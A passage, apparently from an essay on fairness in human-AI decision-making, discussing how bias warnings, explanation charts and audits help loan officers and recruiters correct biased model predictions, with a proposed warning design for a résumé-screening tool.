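A warning about bias saves users from having to find it themselves. In the loan experiment described in the previous section, a warning that the model favoured men did little on its own, but people who had already seen a chart of the model's reasons accepted more women after the warning. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* suggests that without the chart, people who were warned couldn't tell which predictions to overturn. Similarly, in Adebayo and colleagues' study of defective image models, only people who had both a warning and one particular kind of explanation clearly rejected the defective model.

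The warnings may have been most useful to participants who generally trusted AI. These participants made less fair decisions with the biased model, but this tendency weakened after they learned of the bias.

When the model used universities as a proxy for gender, participants made fairer decisions after seeing the chart and both disclosures, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. This drop was to be expected because the repayment data contained the same bias.

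One limitation of the experiment is that participants saw applicants one at a time, without the rest of the pool, so even those who wanted to accept more women had no good way to decide which ones. The warning described the model's overall record and the chart described the individual applicant, but nothing connected them, which suggests that a better warning would make that connection.

A résumé tool could make that connection for the woman who scored 58 by displaying: "Career gaps lower women's scores three times as much as men's on average. This applicant lost 9 points for a gap and would otherwise have scored 67." The first sentence would come from an audit of many cases and the second from the calculation of her score. The recruiter would still have to decide whether the gap matters for the job, but wouldn't have to suspect the bias, look up the proxy or do the arithmetic. Nobody seems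 to have tested such a warning.

If someone knows enough about a bias to write such a warning, it would usually be better to remove the bias from the model. But an employer that rents a model over the internet can't change how it works, and attempts to remove a bias may succeed only superficially. In those cases a warning is a stopgap, and it depends on every recruiter acting on it every time.

### Auditors and users

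In all of these designs, someone working before the decision or separately from it does the hardest part of finding a bias. An auditor can run the model thousands of times, obtain data on group membership under legal safeguards and spend weeks on a result, while a recruiter sees one applicant at a time and has perhaps five minutes.

An auditor who finds a bias can also help more applicants than recruiters who correct it case by case. Suppose a deduction for career gaps wrongly rejects 100 applicants a year. If an auditor finds the deduction and the supplier removes it, all 100 benefit. If recruiters have to notice and correct each case, and do so 41 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, 59 applicants still lose their interviews. But an auditor who overlooks the bias helps nobody, while some recruiters will correct individual cases even without identifying the cause.

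Users also know things that an audit may miss. A recruiter may learn from a covering letter that an applicant spent fourteen months out of work caring for a parent, or may know that a foreign bookkeeping qualification is as demanding as the local one. Hashky and Ragan distinguish governance, technical and operational roles for people in reducing bias, and note that people who oversee a system in use can reduce its biases by overriding it. Managers and policymakers decide whether those people have the time and authority to do so.

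The two kinds of work could support each other. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment with a biased hiring algorithm, people corrected unfair scores without always recognising or reporting a bias. An employer that recorded such corrections could compare them across groups every month. If recruiters kept adding points for applicants with Turkish names, an auditor would have a reason to investigate, even if no recruiter had noticed a pattern. This would work only for biases that make individual scores look wrong, and recruiters who share the tool's prejudice would not correct its scores.
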